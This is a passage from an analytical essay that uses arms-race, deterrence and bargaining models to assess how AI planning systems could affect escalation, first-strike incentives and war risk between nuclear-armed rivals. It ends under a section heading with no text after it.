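The coefficients probably also change as a crisis develops, since Bracken expected the two sides' forces to become more tightly coupled as alert levels rose. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which borrows arms-race equations to study AI agents in finance, traces this concern to Intriligator and Brito, who asked in 1984 when a build-up crosses a threshold instead of settling. Suppose both coefficients are 0.8 but rise to 1.1 once North's readiness has gone up by 30 units. If North opens with a move of 10, the increase in its readiness levels off at 28 and the crisis fades.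 If it opens with 12, the increase would have levelled off at 33, so it crosses the threshold, after which each exchange is larger than the last. Officers who had seen the smaller move end quietly would have little reason to expect the larger one to escalate.

Some evidence supports models of this type over long periods. Ron Smith notes, in a chapter quoted in PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson*, that they seem to describe the military spending of countries such as India and Pakistan well. Applying them to alert levels over hours is an analogy. Nobody has published a reaction coefficient for a working AI planner, although developers could measure one by giving the planner the same crisis, varying the size of the enemy's move, and recording how much its recommendations changed.

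### What speed changes

Speed affects how soon people find out whether the product is above or below 1, but not which it is. With a product of 1.21, each side's rises double in size after about four exchanges. If human staffs need twelve hours for each exchange, doubling takes nearly two days, which leaves time for a phone call or a visit. If two planners and their approving officers need ten minutes, doubling takes a little over half an hour. When the product is 0.64, faster exchanges make the alerts die out sooner.

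Slow reactions can also be dangerous. Faria and Martynyuk add a delay to Richardson's equations, so that each side acts on old figures for its own forces and its rival's. They prove that a long enough delay destabilises even a pair whose restraint outweighs its fear, and they calculate a limit a third as long as an earlier researcher had found. If *a* and *b* are both 1 per day and *k* and *l* are both 0.8, as for the stable pair in the table, the limit is about 21 hours. With a longer delay, each side overshoots because it is responding to old figures, then corrects too much, and swings further each time. The model was meant for arms build-ups, in which parliamentary debates and factory construction cause the delay, but it suggests that prompt, accurate information can calm a rivalry.

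Most warnings about speed cite the stock market. On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster as trading increased. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) found in *The Flash Crash* that the contract's price fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and the price rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. According to the official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause.

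Writers on military AI use the term "flash war" for a conflict that interacting programs escalate faster than people can control. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* compares this to the 2010 stock market flash crash. It argues that each side's system could make a sensible choice for a side trying to win, but that the choices together could be disastrous. That argument seems right. The article also calls high-frequency trading programs the primary drivers of the crash, which goes further than the trading records support. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these programs made the crash worse but did not cause it.

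In other respects markets are a poor guide. One exchange could stop trading for everyone, whereas no authority can pause both sides of a war, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges. A program can place an order in milliseconds, but trucks still take hours to reach a forest, however quickly an AI planner finishes its analysis. Cyberattacks and missile defence come closer to the speed of a market. Share prices recovered because investors could profit by buying shares that had become too cheap, whereas a government can recall its bombers but cannot undo an attack.

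The programs in the flash crash also traded on their own, while an AI planner needs a person to approve its advice. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018) doubted that human approval would be enough to prevent escalation. In their fictional flash war, American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons.

### Whether human approval breaks the loop

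The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that a human in the loop may only delay escalation unless there is a way to halt it on every side. The two-sided model supports part of this argument. If both planners have a coefficient of 1.1 and South's president waits six hours before approving each recommendation, the product of the coefficients is still 1.21, so the alerts still grow, only more slowly. If the president instead cuts every recommended increase by a fifth, South's coefficient falls to 0.88, the product falls to 0.97, and the alerts eventually die out. One government can therefore break the loop alone if it keeps its response far enough below what its planner advises. Waiting gives it time to find a reason to do less or to contact the other side. However, North's planner might classify South's silence as a sign of secret preparations, which is a reason to agree on pauses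 in advance.

Holding back is hard when the threat might be real. The best-known example of such restraint is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who was on duty in September 1983 when the satellite warning system reported an American missile attack. He correctly reported a malfunction instead. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a journal article, warns that automation bias could lead a future officer in Petrov's position to leave the judgement to the machine.

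Petrov later explained that a real American attack would not have begun with only five missiles. He had compared the machine's report with his own idea of how the Americans would fight. An AI planner would supply that idea too, so the officer would have less independent reason to doubt the machine's report. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites experimental work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that supports the general worry. People who monitored a system with a reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid had not flagged, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable indicators.

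Exercises with nuclear and policy specialists have suggested the opposite. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), participants advised a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries, with AI playing a larger part in each round. They discounted information from AI decision-support tools and trusted human sources more, though the exercise did not measure how large this gap in trust was. They accepted a tool for reducing casualties fairly easily, but a tool that analysed the risk of escalation was far more controversial. Some were willing to leave the systems running in a crisis to see how well they performed, but not to rely on them. The participants included AI researchers who knew which questions to ask, and Wehsener and colleagues thought decision-makers without that background would probably have behaved very differently.

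In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) took a group of technology and regional experts through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military actions and explained the likely consequences. The experts first wanted to know how it worked and the reasons for its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. Considering this additional advice slowed the decision. Participants still saw a danger that people would defer to the AI, and one compared having it in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

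These findings are compatible with the evidence for automation bias, because neither exercise put anyone in real danger and both presented unfamiliar systems with no record of success. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that users of a new technology first trust it too much, then too little, until experience brings their expectations into line with its performance. The specialists' distrust in 2023 and 2024 may not last, because models have since become much more capable and American officers have used AI for planning in a real war.

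Distrust of a planner can reduce or increase the risk of escalation. If South's planner recommends an alert, a sceptical president will probably do less than it advises, which weakens the feedback loop. But if the planner correctly identifies North's dispersal as a repeat of the spring exercise, the same scepticism could lead the president to order an alert anyway.

Knowing that the rival uses AI may strengthen reactions. In the Taiwan exercise, experts were told to assume that Beijing had integrated an AI system deeply into its decision-making and removed the human. They then found China's intentions very hard to read because they could not tell whether a move came from a person or a machine. Chivvis and Kavanagh also describe an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed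 Americans than when only a human operator was involved. For this reason, both coefficients in the model could rise even if the two planners gave perfect advice.

### False alarms and time to think

AI might also weaken the feedback loop by removing false alarms that start it. Software that could tell swans from jets, or match a fleet's movements to an exercise schedule, would have made the night in 1956 much less frightening. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that faster recognition of a launch could give leaders more time to consider their response, and that software could prevent mistakes by tired or badly trained people.

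The benefit of using AI to filter out false alarms depends partly on how people treat the alarms that remain. Between 1979 and 1982, American crews had about 1,500 false alarms, or about one a day, which gave them constant practice in finding alarms false. If the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand, and an AI filter removes all but one false alarm a year, an alarm that gets through would still be false about 999 times in 1,000. But an officer who had seen the filter work perfectly for months would probably find that alarm much harder to dismiss.

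Leaders can use time saved on detection either to check a warning or to act on it sooner. If North's system spots South's bombers ten minutes sooner, North's president can use that time to ask whether they are on an exercise, or can disperse the trucks earlier and leave South less time to think. Participants in the 2023 tabletop exercise wanted any AI in nuclear command systems to give leaders more time to check for errors and deception before doing anything irreversible. Whether leaders would use the time that way depends heavily on whether they expect their weapons to survive an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident of their second-strike capability have less reason to accept risky uses of AI to gain speed. A president who expects the missiles to be destroyed within fifteen minutes has a strong reason to use the time the planner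 saves to launch them.

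## The incentive to strike first when both sides have planners

The reciprocal fear of surprise attack can push two rivals with vulnerable missiles towards a war that neither wants. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, illustrated the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot, and either thought is a reason to shoot first. Schelling asked whether two rational people could reason themselves into shooting this way. The answer depends on how much each would lose by shooting first, which an AI planner can estimate for nuclear forces.

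### The threshold for striking first

Suppose North and South must each decide whether to wait or strike, without seeing the other's choice. North loses nothing if both wait. If North strikes while South waits, it loses *a*, the damage from South's surviving weapons. If South strikes while North waits, North loses *b*. If both strike, North loses *c*, which is less than *b* because North's missiles have already left the ground and some of them destroy South's.

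If North puts the chance of a strike by South at *p*, waiting costs *pb* on average and striking costs (1 − *p*)*a* + *pc*. Waiting is better as long as

*p* < *a* / (*a* + *b* − *c*)

Schelling stated the condition as odds. The odds of an attack must stay below *a* divided by *b* − *c*, which is the cost of wrongly attacking divided by the cost of wrongly waiting. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, called the threshold the "critical risk". Three invented cases show how far it can move:

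| Case | *a* | *b* | *c* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 60 | 100 | 80 | 0.75 |
| Planner finds a better counterforce plan | 20 | 100 | 60 | 0.33 |
| Secure forces on both sides | 95 | 100 | 98 | 0.98 |

In an ordinary week, North might put the chance of an attack at 0.01, and it would wait in all three cases. In a crisis, it might put the chance at 0.4. In the starting position, its expected loss is then 40 if it waits and 68 if it strikes, so it still waits. With the better counterforce plan, the expected loss from waiting is still 40, but the loss from striking falls to 36. Striking is now slightly better for North, although South has done nothing new. With secure forces, striking first would barely reduce North's losses, so it would make sense only if North were almost certain of an attack.

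Ellsberg used the critical risk to judge weapons, and it can be used to judge planning software too. He considered a proposal to put unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. They would add little to retaliation, since a surprise attack would destroy them, but they would make an American first strike much more damaging. Soviet leaders would have more to lose by waiting, and American leaders less to lose by striking, so the critical risk would fall for both sides. A better counterforce plan has the same effect, even if no missiles are moved.

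### When both planners find the same plan

If South relies on human staff, North's president learns little about South when North's planner finds a better plan. If South also has a planner, and both systems learned from much the same literature on missile accuracy and satellite orbits, the president has to suspect that South's planner has found something similar. The discovery then both lowers North's threshold for striking first and raises its estimate of the danger from South. The inference is uncertain because the two sides' forces may differ, and a plan for destroying trucks in a garrison does not help against submarines.

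Schelling's first result was that such fears do not build up gradually between rational opponents who know the facts. He gave each side a known chance of attacking when it should not, through madness, error or accident. Suppose each side's chance is 0.2, and each will strike first if it puts the chance of being attacked above a threshold of 0.33. Both wait, and reasoning about each other's reasoning does not change that. Now suppose South's chance is 0.4. North strikes because 0.4 is above its threshold. South would have waited if it faced only North's 0.2, but it knows that North will strike, so it strikes too. War is certain, although the original chances of attack were only 0.2 and 0.4. With thresholds of 0.75, both sides would have waited.

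Fear of attack builds up gradually when each side responds to it by becoming somewhat more likely to attack. Schelling showed how this can happen through a warning system. A side that fears an attack sets its system to react to weaker evidence. That makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to launch on a false alarm, which gives the other side a reason to do the same. In this model, two sides with the same warning system and the same chance of attacking on purpose would do best to have no warning system. That result assumes that the gain from victory exactly equals the loss from defeat, so it is poor advice for nuclear powers. The mechanism applies directly to an AI planner whose owners lower the amount of evidence it needs to recommend a launch.

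Real leaders also lack the exact knowledge that Schelling's rational players have. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) uses a branch of game theory called global games to study what happens when each side has a very good but slightly different private estimate of what peace is worth. The paper separates two motives for attack. The predatory motive is the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, or −*a* in the notation above. The preemptive motive is the saving from attacking an opponent who is also attacking, or *b* − *c*. When both sides know all the payoffs exactly, peace can last as long as neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, a condition that holds in all three cases in the table. When the estimates differ even slightly, peace between equal sides lasts only if *a* is greater than *b* − *c*, that is, only if the threshold is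 above one half.

The figure of one half comes from a chain of reasoning that starts with a president whose estimate of the value of peace is so low that striking is better whatever the other side does. A president with a slightly higher estimate would wait if the other side were sure to wait. But the other side's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so the chance that it strikes is about one half. If that exceeds the threshold at which striking becomes the better choice, this president strikes too. The same argument then applies to slightly higher estimates, until one is high enough to push the threshold above one half. Game theorists call the resulting outcome "risk-dominant". Between equal sides, it is the outcome each would choose if it thought the other equally likely to wait or strike.

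For unequal sides, Chassang and Padro i Miquel's condition amounts to requiring that the two thresholds add up to more than 1. Below that, fear alone is enough for war, even though neither side wants one. If only North has found the better plan and South's numbers have not changed, the sum is 0.33 + 0.75 = 1.08, and peace just survives. If both have found it, the sum is 0.67 and peace fails. North's plan could also make waiting worse for South. If South's *b* rose from 100 to 120, its threshold would fall to 0.6, the sum would be 0.93, and one planner would be enough to end peace. When both sides have planners, a smaller improvement by each is enough. Peace fails once both thresholds drop below 0.5, whereas North's would have to fall below 0.25 if South's stayed at 0.75.

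The same paper gives a reason for reassurance about nuclear weapons: very destructive weapons deter because the loss is almost the same whoever fires first, as in the secure case above. More weapons always help peace when both sides know everything, but under uncertainty a moderate increase can undermine it, because the harm of being hit first may grow faster than the harm of war in general. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that guns may have this effect in civil wars. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2020), an article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, reaches the related result that each side's fear increases the other's when striking first brings a large advantage and conflict does little damage. A good counterforce plan worsens both conditions, so in this respect it makes nuclear weapons more like guns.

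Unequal strength can also make a rivalry more stable, according to Chassang and Padro i Miquel. The stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker side gains little by launching one, provided the weaker side keeps enough weapons to deter an attack. If the weaker side catches up in counterforce planning, both sides could therefore become more nervous.

These theorems assume idealised players who move once or in fixed rounds and cannot communicate. The United States and the Soviet Union both had vulnerable forces for part of the 1950s, and neither attacked. Nobody knows what the real thresholds were, so this history cannot test the rule. It does suggest that leaders can tolerate some danger of this kind without attacking.

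### Whether AI makes nuclear weapons easier to find

The worked cases assume a better counterforce plan, but AI lowers *a* only if it helps an attacker destroy weapons that the defender has protected. States protect them mainly by hardening, such as putting missiles in reinforced silos, and by concealment, such as moving them on trucks or submarines. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that accurate missiles have undercut hardening and advances in remote sensing have undercut concealment. In the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, Press applied the same reasoning to command systems.

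At least one nuclear power would want its planner to look for such a strike. American war plans include the option of preemptive attacks on enemy nuclear forces, command systems and leaders, to limit the damage the United States would suffer in a nuclear war (Acton and Panda, *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, 2026). Russia may have a similar goal, but the other seven nuclear-armed states have not pursued the capability. Many analysts think the effort is futile because adversaries can always take steps to keep enough weapons safe.

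*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), by Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the most detailed recent case that this could change. Pimpale thinks that counterforce has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. In some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a surface wake that radar satellites can detect. In clear weather, satellites that measure depth with pulses of light could find even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres. Neither kind of satellite could follow a submarine continuously, so the attacker would also need underwater drones to trail it. Radar satellites could also find missile trucks. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads and less fallout, which might reduce deaths from millions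 to tens of thousands and so weaken a moral restraint on attacking.

The argument is weaker when the rivals are well matched than when one is far ahead. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so stopping the surviving missiles costs ten times as much as building them. Defence becomes worthwhile if interceptors fall to $100,000 while missiles stay at $1 million, but that is a hundredfold fall, and Pimpale predicts a tenfold one. If AI made both sides' hardware ten times cheaper, a missile would cost $100,000 and an interceptor $1 million, so the retaliating side would keep its cost advantage. Pimpale's warning is explicitly about a large gap in AI capability, which rivals with comparable planners do not have.

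A first strike also faces severe physical obstacles, which two researchers linked to the Carnegie Endowment describe in 80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026). Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide without hearing each other. An attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, because a single survivor could carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy and Lalwani take the threat to missile trucks more seriously, since AI is already good at the kind of pattern recognition needed to spot them in satellite images. They think cyberattacks may be the most plausible route, because an attack on command networks would only need to delay retaliation until the attacker could destroy the launchers.

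Exposure varies greatly from state to state. China keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol, and CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that they are two orders of magnitude noisier than American and Russian ones. In a crisis they would probably have to stay in protected waters, out of range of most of the United States, leaving China to rely on its missile trucks. Software that finds trucks would therefore lower America's *a* against China much more than China's *a* against the United States. But Acton and Panda expect Chinese AI surveillance to put pressure on American planners too, by "potentially threatening (or at least appearing to threaten)" American missile submarines. Even the appearance of a threat may be enough to affect the thresholds.

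### Using AI to hide

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, has argued for years that AI will help the side that hides at least as much as the side that searches. The idea appeared in War on the Rocks in 2019 under the name "fog of war machines", meaning automated systems for planning deception. The bookseller Kraina Książek describes Geist's book on the subject as predicting a world that favors "those who seek to confound". Geist also worked with Burdette (2026) on the RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which includes hiding versus finding among the four competitions.

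ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a fog of war machine, a kind of AI planner that coordinates decoys, times troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage, produces fake radio traffic and occasionally reveals real forces to add to the confusion. Past deceptions often depended on talented amateurs, but software could make the work routine.

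A side that hides its missiles has a numerical advantage over the side trying to destroy them. Suppose North has 20 missile trucks and South has 40 warheads to use against them. South's planner can find and destroy each truck with a probability of 95 per cent. On average one truck survives, and if the misses are independent, the chance that none survives is 36 per cent. Now North adds 80 decoys, perhaps made of wood and canvas, that South's planner cannot tell from real trucks. If South sends one warhead at each of 40 vehicles, it hits about eight real trucks and leaves about twelve untouched. Better software could help South tell real trucks from decoys, but it could also help North build more convincing decoys.

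RAND's study gives two reasons why searching is hard. The stronger one is that no amount of intelligence can extract information that the sensors never collected. If no satellite was overhead when a truck entered a tunnel, a better planner still has to guess. The weaker, mathematical reason is that combining data from many sensors into one picture is "NP-hard", which means that nobody knows a method that always finds the exact answer quickly as the problem grows. NP-hardness describes only the worst cases, though, and computers often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems such as planning delivery routes.

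Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that China's military is already teaching troops to alter how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them. Early-warning software may also help the defender. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that a system that misses fewer real attacks makes a disarming strike less likely to work, because the defender may launch before the missiles arrive.

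If hiding prevents South from following North's trucks, South cannot see whether they are moving to a shelter or to a firing position, so its estimate of *p* becomes less reliable. In the model, the benefits of hiding usually outweigh this drawback. When hiding raises both thresholds to 0.98, even a badly wrong estimate of the danger will rarely lead either side to strike. Nobody has tried to find a whole nuclear arsenal at once in wartime, so the evidence comes from reasoning, simulation and past deceptions. It suggests that states with quiet submarines will probably keep a secure force against a rival of similar ability. States that depend on a few dozen trucks have less margin for error, and for them the contest between decoys and sensors matters most.

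### A planner that is wrongly confident

North's president never sees the true value of *a*, only the planner's estimate. Suppose the planner wrongly reports the better counterforce plan when the real numbers are still those of the starting position. With the chance of an attack at 0.4, the president believes that striking means a loss of 36 and waiting means a loss of 40. The true loss from striking is 68. The error makes striking look slightly better than waiting, when North would otherwise have rejected it easily.

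A planner could overstate a first strike's chance of success by leaving out launchers that the sensors have not seen. It also searches a very large number of plans and recommends the one with the best score, which favours plans whose scores are too high by chance. If 1,000 plans each have a true 40 per cent chance of working, and the planner's estimates typically miss by about ten points in either direction, the top plan will appear to have a chance of about 72 per cent, provided the errors are independent. A human staff that compares five plans makes the same kind of mistake on a much smaller scale. Developers can reduce the effect by scoring the winning plan again with a separate model and fresh data.

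Overconfidence also increases temptation, quite apart from fear. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large the prize must be before a first strike is worth its risks:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage if it does not, and *I* is a fixed cost. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, a strike with a 50 per cent chance of success requires a prize of 1,020 to be worthwhile, while one with a 90 per cent chance requires only 122. If a planner's estimate is 90 per cent when the true chance is 50 per cent, the required prize therefore appears to be about an eighth of its actual size.

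Deception by the defender can help or hurt, because hidden weapons deter an attacker only if it knows that it may not have found them all. If North scatters decoys and South's planner reports that it cannot distinguish them from the real trucks, South's president sees a high *a* and waits. If North instead leaves 20 convincing fakes in the garrison and hides the real trucks in the forest, South's planner may report that it has found all 20. The hidden trucks are just as safe, but the report encourages the attack that they are supposed to deter.

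Sceptics reply that no leader would act on an AI system's report that it had located every enemy nuclear weapon. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept such a report about China's arsenal without question. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target, and if 5 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal survived, the retaliation would still be terrible. A forum essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, likewise concludes that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough of success to justify launching one. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union.

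This argument is less convincing in a crisis than in calm times, when the alternative to striking is peace. A president who thinks an attack is coming compares retaliation by the 5 per cent of enemy weapons that survive a first strike with an attack by all of them. American planning for damage limitation rests on that comparison, since it accepts that some retaliation would get through. The American nuclear monopoly is weak evidence about such a crisis because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons before 1949, so American leaders were tempted to strike first but had no Soviet nuclear attack to fear.

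South, meanwhile, has to worry that North's planner has produced a plan for a disarming strike and that North's president believes it would work. South may know that its trucks are well hidden and that the plan would fail, but North could still attack, and South's retaliation would not undo the damage. Suppose South puts the chance of such an attack at 0.4. If South's threshold for striking first is 0.75, it waits. If its own planner has found a counterforce plan and its threshold is 0.33, it strikes, even if both planners are wrong.

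South also has little evidence. Winter-Levy observes that rivals might not notice when a state starts using AI to process its intelligence, whereas they can count new silos from space. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American first strike, the quantity *p* in the model. *Out of the Loop Again* links bias in such assessments to the Soviet alert during Able Archer 83. An AI planner with the same job would have to estimate, from outside, how much the rival state trusts its own planner's results.

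If a state believes its rival may soon be capable of a disarming strike, it can change how it handles its own weapons long before anyone has that capability. Pimpale expects such a belief to shorten decision times and increase reliance on launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land. *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) adds that nuclear powers would have to take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

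Because a state is safer when its enemy's weapons are safe, Schelling thought it could be worth paying for the enemy's protection. He compared the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it, because they can't do business until both have one. For the same reason, South would benefit if North's planner correctly rated a disarming strike as hopeless. But only North can see that result, and South would have little reason to believe North's account of it.

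## Predicting an opponent who is predicting you

If South could accurately predict what North would do, it would not need to trust North's account of a disarming strike. Some writers hope that AI will supply such predictions and prevent many kinds of war. Their hope rests on the historian Geoffrey Blainey's argument that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". If both sides could correctly forecast who would win, the weaker one could make concessions instead of fighting.

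### How disagreement rules out a deal

James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), examined this argument with a model of bargaining. Two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each ($50 minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain of winning, each expects fighting to be worth $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

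Now let *p*A be North's estimate of its own chance of winning a war over the island, and *p*B South's estimate of its own chance. Let *c*A and *c*B be what the war would cost each side, as a fraction of what the island is worth. North will refuse any share below *p*A − *c*A, and South any share below *p*B − *c*B. No peaceful split satisfies both if

*p*A + *p*B − 1 > *c*A + *c*B

The left side measures how far the two estimates conflict. Suppose war would cost each side 0.1 of the island's value. If North puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and South puts its own at 0.6, the estimates conflict by 0.3 (0.7 + 0.6 − 1), which exceeds the joint cost of 0.2. North then insists on 0.6 of the island's value and South on 0.5, a total of 1.1, so no division satisfies both. If the estimates are 0.55 and 0.45, North would accept 0.45 and South 0.35, which leaves a fifth of the value to bargain over. A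 deal is still possible when the estimates conflict slightly. Estimates of 0.6 and 0.55, for example, conflict by 0.15, which is less than the joint cost of fighting.

The model assumes that leaders dislike taking risks with their countries and that the two sides can divide what they are disputing or compensate each other with money or other concessions. Fearon thinks both assumptions are usually reasonable.

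The 1904 war between Japan and Russia fits the pattern. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about even, so the two estimates added up to nearly 1.5. Russia refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria, and Japan chose war.

An AI planner might have corrected some sources of such disagreement, including leaders' national pride and analysts' different readings of the same complicated facts. But each side may also know things the other does not, and in 1904 this mattered a great deal. Japanese intelligence had a clear picture of Russia's weaknesses in the region, and Japan's leaders knew how much their own army had improved. They could not simply tell the Russians, who had no reason to believe them, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

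Theorists disagree about whether conflicting estimates could cause a war between fully rational states. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, proved that they could not in a broad class of models, because a rational state should learn from its opponent's willingness to fight. If South is ready for war, North should suspect that South knows something and lower its own estimate. In these models, however, war happens only if both sides prefer it to a settlement, whereas a real state can attack one that wants to talk. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*, replied that the proof depends on two implausible assumptions, and that without either of them enough optimism leads to war. Developers could still have a planner lower its estimate of victory when the other side seems unexpectedly willing to fight.

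Agreement about who would win does not guarantee peace either. North may know the military balance exactly but misjudge how much South cares about the island, and demand more than South will give up without a fight. Fearon also describes wars that accurate forecasts could encourage. Suppose both planners correctly predict that South's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 today to 0.2 in five years. Fighting now is worth about half the island to South, but in five years North could make South settle for about a tenth. North might promise not to use its future strength, but nobody could hold it to that promise.

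More information can even make war more likely for a time. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) models a country, here called North, that makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand to another, South. South knows North's true chance of winning a war, but North doesn't, and in this example North starts by treating every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 of the prize's value, North does best to demand 0.9 of the prize, and the probability of war is 0.8. If a war game or a spy then gives North one piece of bad news about its prospects, North cuts its demand to 0.7. But South is now more likely to be the stronger side, and the probability of war rises to 0.84. Good news would have reduced it to about 0.67. North is equally likely to receive either, so the information lowers the average risk of war from 0.8 to about 0.76 in this example, even though bad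 news raises it.

### Limited war between nuclear powers

In all these examples, the two sides' combined costs are less than the value of the prize, which is 1. The conflict between their estimates is at most 1, when both are certain of victory, so if the joint cost of war is greater than 1, a deal always exists, however badly the planners disagree. Nuclear war would cost each country many times what an island is worth, so in this model disagreement over who would win cannot explain why anyone would choose it. Such disagreement can explain a limited conventional war, which might then turn nuclear.

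The stability-instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in the 1960s, holds that a stable nuclear balance makes fighting at lower levels more likely. If neither side can disarm the other, each expects the other to avoid all-out war and so feels freer to start smaller ones. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, contrasts two versions of the idea. In the "red-line" version, fear of nuclear war reliably keeps limited fighting from escalating, so such fighting is fairly safe. In the "brinkmanship" version, limited fighting always carries some risk of nuclear war, and states exploit that risk to extract concessions. Johnson favours the brinkmanship version, but he supports it partly with fictional scenarios about Taiwan, and he notes that research on the paradox relies heavily on the American-Soviet and India-Pakistan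 rivalries.

The bargaining model shows why it matters which version an AI planner adopts. Suppose nuclear war would cost each side 20 times the value of the island. If each thinks a limited war has a 1 per cent chance of turning nuclear, that adds 0.2 to each side's costs, which rise from 0.1 to 0.3. Estimates of 0.7 and 0.6 now leave room for a deal, because they add up to 0.3 more than 1, which is less than the joint cost of 0.6. If both planners instead put the chance of escalation at 0.1 per cent, the joint cost falls to 0.24 and there is no longer room for a deal. If the lower figure is right, the result is a conventional war with a very small nuclear risk. If the chance is really 1 per cent, the two countries have gone to war while underestimating the nuclear risk by a factor of ten.

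Better forecasting might not reduce the danger even when the lower figure is right. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed that better brakes would not make the game of chicken safer, because drivers would go faster to frighten each other as much as before. Johnson expects leaders to respond the same way to AI in NC3 systems.

A wrong forecast of a limited war also means that one side loses unexpectedly. If the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.3, at least one side is too optimistic. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes repeated language-model simulations of future wars between the United States and its nuclear rivals. Nuclear use tended to begin when one side was about to lose the regional war, well before its survival was at stake. Keay reached a similar conclusion from tabletop exercises with people, which makes the finding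 more credible, though neither method reproduces the pressure of a real war.

### What planners cannot see

Intelligence agencies already use AI to anticipate foreign leaders. The US Central Intelligence Agency has built a chatbot that lets its analysts talk to virtual versions of presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). Such a tool can draw on much of what a leader has said and done, but not on what the leader has told nobody or has not yet decided.

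States also have reasons to keep their rivals' forecasts inaccurate. Fearon points out that a government may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it to protect a plan of attack. The forum essay *AI prediction services and risks of war* cites a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori in which states that begin with no secrets create some, for example by arming unpredictably. The essay predicts that better forecasting will reduce the risk of war between a great power and a weak one, but have little effect on the risk between great powers, because each would try to make the other's forecasts inaccurate. That seems plausible, although the essay offers no data on AI.

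Outsiders can't easily detect a state's use of AI, and the forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this makes it harder for rivals to agree on their relative strength. If a good AI planner raises South's chance of winning from 0.45 to 0.55 and North doesn't know that South has one, their estimates of that chance will differ by 0.1 even if both sides reason perfectly. Spies inside the rival's AI project could reduce the gap.

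Past improvements in intelligence give some reason for optimism. Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke found that between 1950 and 2010, countries with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to take part in disputes with many deaths. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they explained that satellites make surprise attacks harder. This works even if the two sides disagree about who would win, which suggests that AI would help more by detecting preparations for an attack than by forecasting the result of a war.

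### Opponents who avoid being predicted

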